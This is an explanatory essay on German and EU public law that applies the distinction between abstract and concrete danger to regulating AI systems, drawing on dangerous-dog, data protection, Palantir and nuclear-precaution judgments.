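# Regulating AI systems by their abstract danger rather than by individual harmful outputs

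## What is the difference between an abstract and a concrete danger?

In German and other continental European law, an abstract danger is a type of situation, conduct or thing that, by general experience, tends to lead to harm. The state can make a rule for the whole type before anything has gone wrong. A concrete danger exists when, in a particular case, harm will probably follow soon unless someone steps in. The distinction comes from police law, the body of law under which authorities protect the public from harm. In 2022 Ralf Poscher, a German scholar of public law, applied the distinction to artificial intelligence (AI). He argued that data protection law should judge an AI system as a whole, by the danger it poses and the measures that reduce that danger, even if nobody can trace what happens inside it.

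A chatbot that answers questions about medicines can pose both kinds of danger. Suppose a user has taken a double dose of a heart drug by mistake, and the chatbot is about to recommend a third dose. This is a concrete danger, because a particular person will come to harm within hours unless someone stops the reply. Now suppose testers put ten thousand questions about medicines to chatbots of the same design, and fifty of the answers recommend a harmful dose. The design is an abstract danger, because if many people ask such questions, some of them will get such an answer, though nobody can yet say who, when or in which reply. Blocking the one reply protects the one user, while a rule for the design, such as a duty to check every dose against a medical database, protects people no authority will ever hear about.

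### When a possible harm counts as a danger

Abstract and concrete danger both build on the concept of danger, in German *Gefahr*. *Gefahr und allgemeines Lebensrisiko* (Wallenfels, 2023), a study of how public law treats everyday risks, gives the usual definition. A danger is a situation that, if events take their course, is sufficiently likely to harm a protected interest in the foreseeable future. Protected interests are those the law guards against harm, such as life, health, property, liberty or equal treatment.

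The requirement of a danger limits what the police may do. Huber, in *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law*, traces this limit to the Kreuzberg judgment of 14 June 1882. The Berlin police had banned tall buildings around the Kreuzberg monument to the wars against Napoleon, hoping that a clear view of it would foster patriotic feeling. A landowner who wanted to build a four-floor house sued and won. The Prussian Higher Administrative Court held that the general police power served to counteract dangers, and that protecting the view of a monument did not do this. In many areas of German administrative law, authorities still have no power to act without a danger, however good their aims.

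Whether a danger exists depends on a forecast of harm. Kirchhof, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, explains in the lecture notes *Gefahr und Störung* (2011) that officials must base this forecast on facts, general experience, police experience and scientific knowledge. Courts then assess the forecast by what the officials knew when they acted. If a careful and competent official would have expected harm, the measure stays lawful even when the threat turns out to have been harmless.

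German lawyers use a sliding scale to decide whether a probability is "sufficient", so the graver the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be. Heißenhuber (2026), in *Abgrenzungen der Gefahrbegriffe*, an overview from Bavaria's college for public servants, gives the example of an ownerless suitcase in an airport terminal. The police may clear the terminal even though the chance of a bomb is fairly small, because lives are at stake. An equally small chance that the suitcase will leak shampoo onto the floor would not justify that. Kirchhof adds that the right the state interferes with also matters, so a mild measure needs less justification than a harsh one. On this reasoning, one bad answer in two hundred may be tolerable in a chatbot that recommends films but far too many in one that recommends drug doses.

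Wallenfels rightly considers the scale incomplete, because severity and probability do not settle whether something counts as a danger. Fireworks on New Year's Eve injure people with near certainty, and broken bottles at street carnivals cut feet and tyres every year, yet the law tolerates both. City trees drop branches, but they also make cities healthier. Someone must also decide which activities society is prepared to accept along with their harms, which is a value judgement that measurement cannot replace.

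### From danger to residual risk

An authority often knows too little to make a confident forecast, or considers harm less likely. German law has separate terms for these situations, roughly ordered by how much the authority knows and how likely the harm is.

| Concept | What the authority knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete danger | Enough to forecast harm in this case with sufficient probability | A chatbot about to recommend a third dose |
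| Suspected danger | There are signs of danger, but too little information for a forecast | Calves that may have received hormones |
| Risk, in the narrower German sense | Harm is possible, but its probability is too low or the science too uncertain, and better knowledge will not come soon | A food preservative with unknown long-term effects |
| Residual risk | Safeguards are in place, and by all experience harm is practically out of the question | A licensed nuclear plant |

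Huber recounts a Federal Court of Justice case in which officials suspected that a farmer had fed hormones to a herd of calves and had the animals slaughtered to find out. The feed turned out to have been lawful, but the court upheld the slaughter because there was no other way to settle the question. Huber reports that most courts and scholars treat a suspected danger as a weak form of danger that allows the authority only to investigate. Kirchhof is stricter, holding that the general police power requires a real danger, so an investigation that interferes with fundamental rights needs its own basis in a statute.

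Risk in the German sense differs from suspicion because no investigation can settle the matter within a reasonable time. State action against such possible harm is called precaution, and it needs its own constitutional justification. The European Union's AI Act uses "risk" more broadly, for the probability of harm combined with its severity. Huber explains residual risk through nuclear law. Nobody would have accepted a system in which the state began to supervise a reactor only once harm was probable, so legislators and courts required the probability to be reduced until an accident seemed practically impossible. Residual risk is the probability that remains, which the public has to accept.

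Legislators and courts have since added finer categories of danger. Bavaria's police act includes "impending danger", which covers cases where the police expect a serious attack but do not yet fully know where, when or how it will happen. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) addressed long-term police observation in its *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 14 November 2024* (2024). It required a "specific danger", its English term for a concrete danger, or at least an "identifiable danger" for particularly intrusive covert surveillance.

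### A type instead of a case

Abstract and concrete danger require the same degree of probability, according to Wallenfels's summary of the case law of the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for most disputes between citizens and authorities. The difference is that a concrete danger is forecast for a single case and an abstract danger for the typical case. Since at least 1970, the court has rejected the view that abstract danger is a weaker form of concrete danger.

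Wallenfels finds this formula correct but imprecise, and refines it with an earlier analysis by Poscher. In that analysis, every statement of probability rests on how often an outcome occurs within some class of events, and the two kinds of danger differ in how one defines the class. For an abstract danger, the class contains everything that shares the typical features of the type. For a concrete danger, it contains only events that also share every other relevant feature of the case. If T stands for the typical features and C for the other relevant features, the abstract judgement concerns P(harm | T) and the concrete judgement concerns P(harm | T, C). Adding C can raise or lower the probability.

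To find out whether bridges of a certain construction are abstractly dangerous, an engineer looks at the usual fatigue of the material and the usual load. To find out whether one particular bridge will collapse, the engineer also looks at what it stands on, since porous ground may make it far more dangerous than other bridges of the same construction. A particular thing can also be less dangerous than its type, as with lifts without an inner door, a case that the Federal Administrative Court decided in 1973. If such lifts typically injure people, each typical one in an ordinary block of flats is a concrete danger too. A lift of the same kind in a training centre for athletes may be harmless, but a regulation against the type will still cover it. Lawyers defend this imprecision by arguing that general rules have to generalise, and that authorities could not otherwise manage things that exist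 in large numbers. The owner of the harmless lift may reasonably feel that the state has treated unlike cases alike.

Wallenfels points out that if a species of tree were abstractly dangerous, any typical tree of that species would also be concretely dangerous. Some courts were therefore wrong to hold that falling branches pose no concrete danger because the threat is merely "abstract".

Abstract and concrete dangers also differ in how precisely one can describe the expected harm. For a concrete danger, Heißenhuber asks who, where, when and how, and expects answers to most of these questions, though not a name or an hour. In Poscher's analysis, a state may consider a terrorist attack highly probable and still face no concrete danger as long as nobody knows the place, time, attackers or targets. Similarly, a chatbot with millions of users may be almost certain to harm someone this year, but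 the probability of harm in any single conversation is tiny and the victim is unknown. An authority that could act only on concrete dangers would therefore have few grounds to intervene.

The two concepts also open different powers. Kirchhof sets out the basic rule: an order under the general police power requires a concrete danger, while for a police regulation, which binds everyone, an abstract danger is enough. Durner, in *Der Gefahrbegriff*, a set of lecture slides, ties the two concepts to separate sections of one North Rhine-Westphalian statute in the same way. Once a regulation is in force, the two powers connect. Public security includes the legal order itself, so according to Kirchhof anyone who breaks the regulation thereby creates a concrete danger. Carried over to the chatbot, this means that an inspector who finds the dose check switched off could order the operator to turn it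 back on without waiting for a bad answer. (Criminal law has a counterpart in endangerment offences.)

The division has exceptions. In Bavaria, an abstract danger also suffices for some mild measures in single cases, such as checking a passing car's number plate on the motorway against the list of wanted vehicles. Heißenhuber reports that one leading commentator would require the test of probability only when an authority issues a regulation, not for such light intrusions.

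### The dangerous-dog judgments of 2002

In June 2000 two bull-type terriers killed a boy, and almost every German state passed new rules on dogs, as Singer recounts in a Munich dissertation. Judges then had to decide how much evidence a regulation needs after such an accident. Lower Saxony issued its ordinance on 5 July. *Rechtmäßigkeit der Kampfundeverordnung* (2002), a legal opinion by the research service of another state's parliament, the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, describes what the ordinance did.

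The ordinance sorted dogs by breed. Private owners could no longer keep or breed bull terriers, American Staffordshire terriers, pit bulls or their crosses. Anyone who already had such a dog could apply for an exemption, which required a clean record, expert knowledge and a dog that passed a temperament test. If the dog passed, the owner had to have it sterilised and could take it out only on a leash and with a muzzle. If it failed because of exceptional aggression that seriously endangered people, it had to be put down. Dogs of eleven other breeds, including the Rottweiler and the Dobermann, had to wear a leash and muzzle in public unless the authority granted an exception.

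Several owners sued. In May 2001 the state's Higher Administrative Court struck down much of the ordinance, partly because it gave owners no adequate way to prove that their own dog was harmless, and partly because it left out German shepherds, which had a comparable record of incidents. On 3 July 2002 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the result for a more basic reason. Lower Saxony's police act authorised ordinances against dangers, and in the court's view the state had only a suspicion of danger.

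The court accepted that certain breeds might carry an inherited tendency to excessive aggression. But researchers disagreed about how much breed mattered compared with upbringing, training, the owner's competence and the immediate situation. The court found no meaningful statistics, other knowledge from experience or genetic studies that could resolve this disagreement.

An expert report by J. Unshelm, which the parliamentary opinion quotes, found that bull-type terriers were over-represented in fights between dogs in Frankfurt, but so were German shepherds, boxers and several other breeds. Files from Munich also pointed to shepherds and Rottweilers, and showed that 80 per cent of the owners had either failed to intervene or egged their dogs on. Unshelm concluded that a breed's record depends heavily on how many irresponsible and aggressive people choose to buy it. A high bite rate may therefore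 reflect the owners as much as the dogs. Singer adds that researchers who evaluated the official temperament tests found no sign that bull-type terriers were typically more aggressive.

The court held that the gravity of the harm could not make up for the thin evidence. Under the sliding scale, an authority may act on a lower probability when the threatened harm is severe, but it has no such leeway in deciding whether the facts support a forecast at all. A suspicion that a whole type of dog is dangerous remains a suspicion, even if the possible harm is a child's death. At most, the court thought, suspicion might have justified compulsory temperament tests, provided that a dog that passed faced no further restrictions.

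The court reasoned that going further was a matter for parliament, because letting the executive restrict everyone's freedom on a more or less well-founded suspicion would put the guarantees of the rule of law and democracy in doubt. Parliament has to decide whether to guard against harms that nobody has proved or ruled out, how much protection to aim for, and by what means. It usually does so by writing "precaution" into the statute that empowers the executive, as the German laws on nuclear energy and genetic engineering do. The research service read the judgments to mean that parliament need not list the breeds itself, as long as it expressly empowers a ministry to take precautions. Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia both passed dog acts that December. The purpose clause of the North Rhine-Westphalia act, published in GV. NRW. (2002), includes both averting dangers from dogs and taking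 precautions against possible dangers.

The factual question was closer than the judgments of 2002 suggest. In July 2001 the Constitutional Court of Rhineland-Palatinate had upheld a similar list of three breeds. It held that the ministry could take one side in a scientific dispute as long as it had gathered the facts reliably and was not obviously wrong. The court also thought the ministry should compare breeds by incidents relative to their numbers, and the three breeds stood out on that measure. The courts disagreed partly because they had different roles, since the Rhineland-Palatinate judges expressly limited themselves to a light review of expert questions. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court noted the Federal Administrative Court's position that rules based on breed alone require a special act of parliament, but Wallenfels reports that it also saw a clear over-representation of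 four breeds in the bite statistics.

### What would count as evidence against a chatbot

A regulator needs facts to establish an abstract danger, just as for a concrete one, and those facts must concern the feature that the rule picks out. The Federal Administrative Court did not object to rules based on a dog's size or the force of its bite, and its reasoning did not affect rules for dogs that had already attacked someone. It rejected breed as a criterion because the link between breed and harm was disputed. A regulator who singled out chatbots by their maker or the size of the underlying model would face the same objection, unless tests or incident records tied that feature to harm. Incident records alone can mislead, because a chatbot may have a bad history only because it attracts people who are looking for trouble, much as some breeds attract aggressive owners.

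Wallenfels imagines that one per cent of poodles, two per cent of shepherds and three per cent of bull terriers bite someone each year. Such figures would rank the breeds objectively, but someone would still have to decide what rate makes a breed dangerous. A regulator who knew how often a chatbot gives harmful answers would have to make the same kind of decision.

The facts are harder to establish for AI because many systems run on opaque models, whose particular outputs nobody can reliably trace to understandable internal causes. But a finding of abstract danger may not require an explanation of the mechanism. The Federal Administrative Court mentioned statistics and experience as alternatives to genetic research, which suggests that a well-documented pattern of harm can be enough.

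The pattern will also depend on safeguards, the technical or organisational measures that make harm less likely or less severe, or that correct it. For this purpose, a chatbot that checks each dose against a database is a different type of system from one that does not. Developers may set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer then has to produce the facts, whereas in the dog cases the state had to show that the breeds were dangerous and lost because it could not.

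## Why judge an AI system as a whole rather than each thing it does?

A regulator who tests a chatbot with ten thousand questions is judging a type of system. Under European data protection law, by contrast, each use of a person's data has traditionally needed its own justification. Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, argues that self-learning systems make this case-by-case approach impossible in practice, and that lawyers have misunderstood what data protection is for. The argument is about personal data and mostly about the state. Whether it also supports judging chatbots by their design, when the worry is harmful answers, depends on which of its steps hold only for data.

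### Poscher's argument

The traditional view treats personal data much like property. Someone who borrows a bicycle without asking infringes the owner's right, even if the bicycle comes back undamaged. In the same way, an authority infringes a right each time it collects, stores, combines or passes on personal data, even if nobody is harmed. If the police scan a number plate and then check it against a database of stolen cars, they commit two infringements. This view builds on a 1983 judgment on the national census, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave individuals a right to decide when and within what limits others may use their data. Poscher observes that the court has since dropped the language of ownership, but that lawyers still count infringements as if data were property.

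His case against this view runs roughly as follows.

1. On the traditional view, every act of processing personal data infringes a fundamental right and needs a justification, either consent or a statute.
2. To apply this view, one has to know which data a system processed, how often, and in combination with what.
3. With a self-learning system nobody knows this, including its programmers, because the system has adjusted itself over as many as millions of cycles.
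4. So nobody can apply the traditional view to such systems.
5. Processing data does no harm as such. Harm arises when someone uses the data in a way that affects another interest, such as liberty, property or equal treatment.
6. Data protection is therefore not a separate right with data as its object. It extends every other fundamental right, so that each already protects people against the abstract dangers of data processing.
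7. An abstract danger depends on how a system typically works in its setting, so the law should assess the system in its setting.

The first four steps show only that the traditional view conflicts with self-learning systems. One could resolve the conflict by keeping the view and forbidding the systems, as the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, nearly did for air passengers' data in 2022. To show that the law should change instead, Poscher needs the claim that processing alone does no harm and his "no-right thesis" that data protection is not a right of its own.

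Poscher supports this by comparing data protection with other rights. Ordinarily, people cannot sue just because the habits of the police make it more likely that they will break up a demonstration. They have to wait until the police do so or are about to. Courts make exceptions for some concrete dangers, as when the Federal Constitutional Court found that a criminal trial would infringe the rights of a defendant who risked a heart attack in the courtroom. Data protection begins much earlier. The state may not normally keep a list of its citizens' religious or political convictions, because officials could use it to discriminate, even if no official has done so or plans to. In his view, the ban on the list is an early form of protection against discrimination.

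Other misuses of data threaten other rights. Poscher cites a case from the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in which a stalker obtained a victim's address from public authorities and used it to find and kill her. He also points out that the judges in the 1983 case worried about freedom of assembly, since people may stay away from meetings if the state records who attends. He adds that the Court of Justice always cites data protection together with another right, usually privacy. This fits the thesis but does not prove it, because courts often apply several independent rights to the same facts.

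### What a court or regulator would examine

If Poscher is right, lawyers should first ask which substantive right a system endangers. When he was vice dean of his law faculty, he asked the university's alumni network for the addresses of the faculty's graduates. The network refused because the graduates had not consented in writing. The refusal was correct on the traditional view, but it is hard to name any liberty or equality interest that the faculty would have threatened by learning the addresses.

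The law could also ignore dangers that are too small to matter. A healthy tree in a city park may fall in a storm and hurt someone, but German courts have consistently refused to treat this as a reason to cut healthy trees down, because they regard it as an everyday risk that people accept when they walk through a park. Poscher wants a similar threshold for everyday digital life. His doctor once asked him to sign a form citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation so that the assistants could call him by name from the waiting room. If the doctor treats cancer, another patient who hears the name might start a rumour that reaches an employer just as a contract is up for renewal. But patients accepted the same risk when doctors kept their files on paper.

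Safeguards can bring a system below the threshold. An AI system that uses anonymised data to plan public services always carries some risk that someone will identify the people behind the data, but strong protection may reduce that risk to no more than others people live with. Poscher's own example of a harmless design is the Corona-Warn-App, Germany's contact-tracing app during the pandemic, which is not an AI system. It avoided storing personal data centrally, which left almost nothing to abuse.

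The comparison with trees has a weakness, because companies decide which digital risks become common, whereas nobody designs a storm. If the threshold depended only on what people were used to, a company could raise it by spreading a risky practice. Poscher expects the threshold to shift over time but does not say how to set it. Setting it will require the same kind of value judgement that Wallenfels found behind the law's tolerance of fireworks.

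The largest change is that nobody would need a full account of what happens inside the system. Poscher instead asks for an analysis of its risks and an evaluation of the measures that reduce, manage, correct or compensate for them in actual use. In 2020 the *New York Times* reported an arrest that followed from a false match by facial recognition software. The traditional question would be whether the police could lawfully process the man's photograph. Poscher asks how often the software is wrong and what officers do with a match, and he concludes that the law must require the police to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. He therefore assesses the officers and their procedures as well as the software. If researchers learned to interpret the inner workings of such software, his approach would still apply, and they would have another way to test the system.

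### The Charter and the retention of data

Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights seems to contradict the no-right thesis outright. It gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data concerning them. Others may process the data only fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legal basis. People may see their data and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. Poscher replies that the drafters wrongly believed that courts in Germany and elsewhere had created a new right with data as its object. He may be right about the history, but a court cannot set aside an article of the Charter because its drafters misread earlier cases. Albers (2026), in *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law*, notes that in 2016 the Court of Justice expressly called Article 8 distinct from the right to private life in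 Article 7.

The Court of Justice also holds that retaining data is an interference in itself. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on telephone and internet records, it applied this to traffic and location data, even if the data are not sensitive and no one has suffered inconvenience. Poscher quotes the passage as an example of the view he rejects.

His best reply is to distinguish whether an interference exists from how serious it is. Once the Court has found an interference, it still has to decide whether the interference was justified, and there it looks at much the same dangers as Poscher would. Albers finds that the Court's judges have worried about comprehensive profiles, constant surveillance, people no longer daring to do lawful things, and the loss of professional secrecy. The two approaches therefore consider similar facts at different points in the analysis.

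The two views still differ in practice, because the Court requires the state to have a legal basis even for trivial processing, while Poscher requires one only above the threshold. The Court's rule is clumsy in cases like the alumni addresses, but it has the advantage of applying before anyone knows what a database could be used for, so an authority cannot collect data first and argue later that the danger was small.

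Albers also rejects the idea behind the no-right thesis, and notes in a footnote that Poscher takes a different view. She argues that data protection is a distinct part of fundamental rights, not merely an accessory to the familiar ones. To apply freedom of assembly to a police database, for example, lawyers have to know what data the police collect, how they link them, what they might infer, and what could then happen to the people concerned. Without regulation, it's possible that nobody outside the police knows any of this. The law therefore needs a basic level of rules that limit and structure processing and inform people about it. Lawyers can then apply specific rights at a second level, which they couldn't do without the first.

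This objection also applies to Poscher's own test, because a regulator cannot assess a system's danger if nobody has to record what the system is for. He could answer that records, limits on purpose and duties to inform are safeguards against abstract dangers. But people would presumably want to see and correct their data even in a system that proved harmless. A law that grants them this comes close to recognising a separate right after all.

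Albers also criticises the property model, objecting that the Federal Constitutional Court treats data like a ball that people can hold or pass on. She wants lawyers to consider the knowledge, decisions and consequences that data lead to. Bieker, in *The Right to Data Protection*, likewise keeps an independent right but gives it a structural side that concerns democratic society as a whole. So one can reject the no-right thesis, the most contested part of Poscher's argument, and still judge AI systems as a whole.

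### Passenger data and the right to a remedy

Poscher considers opacity a bigger problem when a machine's result counts against a particular person. For example, the EU's directive on passenger name records requires member states to screen the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the Union. A special unit in each state compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects, or with criteria that suggest involvement in terrorism or serious crime. If the computer finds a match, an official has to review it individually before other authorities receive it.

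In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out machine learning that can change the criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. The Court also reasoned that if a program is opaque, it may be impossible to understand why it picked out a passenger. This could make the official's review pointless and deprive the passenger of the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, especially the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

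The Court also ruled that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, although the authorities may keep the criteria secret during the administrative procedure. Once a case is in court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

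In the European Law Institute's newsletter, Rotenberg (2022) concluded from such developments that the legal status of AI techniques will stay unclear until someone can trace their results, however impressive those results are. Poscher and the Court both start from the fact that nobody can trace what the system does. Poscher would respond by changing the legal standard, whereas the Court excluded the system.

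The judgment gives two reasons, and how widely it applies depends on which one is used. The first rests on a single word in the directive, as the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* also points out, and other laws may not contain that word. It also covers only systems that change while in use, not models that a developer trains once and then leaves unchanged. The second, based on the right to a remedy, applies to both kinds of model and could apply under many other laws.

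Poscher's best reply would be that people need reasons for a decision more than for a calculation. If an official may act only on independent grounds for suspicion, a passenger can contest those grounds, just as a suspect can contest the evidence that the police found after a facial match. The Court forbids the units to pass on a hit unless the review yields something that can support a reasonable suspicion. Discrimination, however, rarely shows in a single hit. Detecting it usually requires testing the system by comparing how often it wrongly flags members of different groups. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, a study of the judgment, notes that the Court addressed discrimination in both the automated processing and the manual review, so the Court too considered the system as a whole.

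The reply is only partly convincing. An official who receives a hit without a reason has nothing specific to check, and will be tempted either to trust the machine or to search the passenger's records for something suspicious. Nobody can explain why the passenger was flagged, either. Testing the whole system is useful when a state uses AI to single people out, but it does not adequately replace giving a reason in each case.

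### The judgment on police data analysis

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought software from the American company Palantir and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It brought together previously separate police databases and let officers search them for links between people, places and events. 2,099 people had access by late 2022. The police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, roughly 12,000 of them as a precaution to prevent crimes and the rest to avert a danger. Hamburg passed a statute almost identical to Hesse's but had not yet used it.

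In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court followed the traditional view in holding that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software uses. One of the eight judges was Gabriele Britz. According to Poscher, she was the first scholar to describe the German right as an "accessory" to other rights.

However, the judges did not need to know what the software had done with any individual record. This weakens Poscher's claim that the traditional view fails once nobody can list the acts of processing, because a court can treat the whole analysis as one interference and then ask how serious it might become. The ruling also shows why his description of data protection as protection in advance is appealing, since the complainants won against Hamburg's statute before the police had run any analysis under it.

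The court judged how serious the interference was by looking at the design of the powers. It asked how much data the police could use and from what sources, whether they had to search for something specific, and whether the software would rate how dangerous a person was. It also considered errors, discrimination and how difficult the results were to check. It listed safeguards that made the interference less serious, including separating datasets by purpose, admitting only a few qualified officers, leaving out biometric data and keeping the platform off the internet. Most of these factors would also appear in the risk analysis that Poscher proposes.

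The German judges were more flexible about self-learning systems than their colleagues in Luxembourg. They accepted that such systems can drift so far from their original programming that the state loses oversight of them, but they still allowed the police to use them if special procedural safeguards provide enough protection despite the reduced scrutiny. The rule is stricter for analysis that begins before there is an identifiable danger. Parliament can permit such analysis only if the statute itself limits the data and methods and expressly excludes self-learning systems.

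Neither state had set such limits. The court declared Hamburg's provision on preventing crimes void and allowed Hesse to keep using its own until the end of September 2023 under much stricter conditions. It did not decide whether the existing procedural safeguards were adequate for AI, because the complainants had not argued the point sufficiently.

Poscher can fairly say that the judges assessed a system and its dangers, whatever they called it. The traditional label still mattered because it meant that the states needed a precise statute from the start. If the police could skip the statute by showing that their system was safe enough, they would in effect be judging their own powers. Kolain (2025), in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*, reports that the German states had so far found no constitutional way to use Palantir's software, and warns that a statute will fail if it leaves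 the technical details to the police. The civil rights group GFF, which was behind the complaints that led to the 2023 judgment, has brought two more, against rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

### From processing data to giving harmful answers

Poscher writes about what AI systems do with personal data, but his argument could be extended to harmful outputs, such as a chatbot's recommendation of a fatal dose. The extended argument would be that nobody can check every answer in advance, reliably explain why the model gave it, or predict the next one, so the law should assess the system and its safeguards.

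The argument from scale carries over well. If the medical chatbot answers a million questions a day, one harmful answer in two hundred comes to about 5,000 a day. An authority that dealt with them one by one would have to find them among a million, and would usually come too late. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten would prevent 4,500 a day, although nobody would know whom it had saved. (Measuring whether a safeguard really stops nine in ten is a problem of its own.)

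Unpredictability is another reason to judge the system as a whole. A chatbot may answer the same question differently from one user to the next, so an order to withdraw one bad answer does little for the next person who asks. Opacity is a weaker reason here than it was for data processing. For data, Poscher's problem was that nobody could even list the individual acts of processing, whereas a chatbot's answers can be read and stored, even though their causes are hidden. Authorities could therefore judge answers one at a time, but this would prevent little harm.

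Poscher can disregard the individual act of data processing because it does no harm as such, but this reasoning does not apply to an AI system's answers. A false accusation can damage a reputation as soon as others read it, and a patient who follows bad advice about a heart drug may die. The law cannot treat such an answer only as a sign that the system is dangerous, because it may also have injured someone who can claim compensation. The everyday-risk threshold likewise does not settle whether anyone was harmed. If a court refuses to have a healthy tree cut down and it later falls on someone, that person has still been hurt.

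The extended argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the original. To prevent harm, regulators should judge the system as a whole, but single answers still matter to the people they injure and as evidence of how the system behaves. The objection about remedies is also weaker for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, because its answers are not official decisions that must come with reasons. The objection applies in full if an authority uses the same model to decide who receives a benefit.

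The extension also changes whom the law restrains. In Poscher's argument, abstract danger gives citizens a claim against the state, so an authority that wants to process their data has to justify itself early. With a private chatbot, the state would rely on abstract danger to restrict a company and its users. Poscher addresses this only in a footnote, where he says that if the state has a duty to protect people from one another, that duty would also cover dangers at this early stage. Such a duty may explain why the state should act, but not how much it may demand. The company has rights, as the dog owners did in 2002, and to restrict it an authority needs both evidence of the danger and a statute that allows it to act.

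## When may the state act before a concrete danger exists?

German law lets the state act before a concrete danger exists in two situations. If a type of thing is abstractly dangerous, the executive can regulate it under ordinary police law. If the evidence is too weak to establish an abstract danger, parliament can still authorise precaution, as the judges in the dangerous-dog cases pointed out. Precaution is harder to limit, because almost anything might turn out to be harmful. German courts developed the limits mainly in a dispute about nuclear power, and the EU courts did so in cases about products such as antibiotics and weedkillers.

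### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. It was to be a fast breeder, which produces plutonium for use as fuel. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, operators could get a licence only if they took every precaution against damage that was necessary given existing scientific knowledge and technology. A higher court thought that parliament should have set more specific criteria for such a momentous technology, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

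Under police law alone, the state would have had to wait until an accident was sufficiently likely, which, as Huber observed, nobody would have accepted. The likelihood was also hard to estimate. *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten 2012) quotes the court's remark that an estimate of risk depends largely on observing how often similar events have happened. There were few such observations for a new kind of reactor, and the only way to collect more would have been to let reactors fail, when a single failure could make a whole region uninhabitable.

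The act therefore required authorities to do much more than prevent probable accidents. They had to consider every risk specific to the plant and keep the probability of an accident as low as possible, with a lower probability required where the consequences would be worse. The court called this the principle of the best possible protection. The court also explained why parliament could leave the details open. If a statute refers to "generally recognised" technical rules, authorities only need to find out what most practitioners think, but the rules lag behind new technology. Referring to the "state of the art" reduces the lag, and referring to existing scientific knowledge reduces it further. The judges thought a fixed list of safety measures would have made people less safe as knowledge advanced, even though it might have looked more precise.

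Even the best possible protection leaves a residual risk. The act did not accept any damage from the plant, but it allowed a licence even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The court reasoned that whatever people learn from experience is provisional and may be corrected by the next experience. Kersten adds that the freedoms of research, profession and property protect the risky activities that drive technology forward. A state that demanded certainty would have to forbid most of these activities.

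The court held that parliament had chosen nuclear power and was politically responsible for the consequences, and that judges had no legal standard by which to make a better choice. The farmer might have objected that he had never agreed to bear this risk for other people's electricity. In return, state bodies must continue to make every effort to recognise possible dangers early, and parliament may have to reconsider its decision if new developments cast doubt on it. Huber calls this a kind of experimental legislation, in which parliament may allow a risk that later proves to be a danger, provided that it first collected all the available information and amends the law once it knows better.

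### What it means to rule out a catastrophe

The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) applied these principles in a case about experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the experiments would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for the experiments to run at lower energies until someone had disproved the warning empirically.

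The judges refused to hear the case, but they used a sliding scale like the one in police law to decide when the state must act. If many people could suffer serious harm, an early sign that events are heading that way is in principle enough to require it to act. A scientific project that could have apocalyptic consequences is acceptable only if current science and technology practically rule out those consequences.

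To decide whether a catastrophe was "practically excluded", the court looked at the quality of the reasons for and against. It did not require a probability of zero or name a number. If scientists discuss a comprehensible way in which the catastrophe could happen, or at least cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any participation of its own in the activity. If the chain of events is merely hypothetical and no reasonable doubt about the established science supports it, all citizens have to bear the residual risk.

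The physicists had several independent reasons for confidence. The accelerator might not create black holes at all. If it did, they should evaporate at once, according to Stephen Hawking's theory. If Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays had still always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing any harm. The minority who worried claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the woman could not explain coherently how the disaster she feared would happen. The judges thought that if isolated warnings were enough, authorities could no longer tell the relevant ones from baseless predictions.

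The test has a weakness, because a lone warning is sometimes correct. The court partly addressed this by requiring the government to consider all tenable scientific findings and carry out a risk analysis before relying on the majority.

### When the state has to act

The woman and the farmer both relied on the state's duty to protect its citizens. Fundamental rights had traditionally protected people from the state. According to Huber, Germans became more aware in the 1970s that pollution, nuclear plants and terrorism also threatened their lives, and that other citizens were often responsible. In a judgment on abortion, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the right to life and human dignity require the state to protect those who cannot protect themselves. Courts and scholars later extended this duty to hostages, people living near airports and nuclear plants, and consumers.

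In its 2021 order on climate change, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the state's duty to protect begins before anyone has suffered harm and applies whoever or whatever causes the threat. Unlike a right against interference, which defines what the state must refrain from doing, the duty leaves open what the state should do, so parliament chooses the strategy. The court finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal.

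Few states would fail this test. Germany's climate act passed it because the act aimed at greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 and required emissions to fall step by step, although the court objected on another ground, that the act left too much of the burden to the years after 2030. A legislature might breach its duty if it did nothing about medical chatbots despite good evidence of fatal advice, or if it required only a warning label after studies had shown that patients ignore it. But nobody could use the duty to make parliament choose licensing over, say, compulsory testing.

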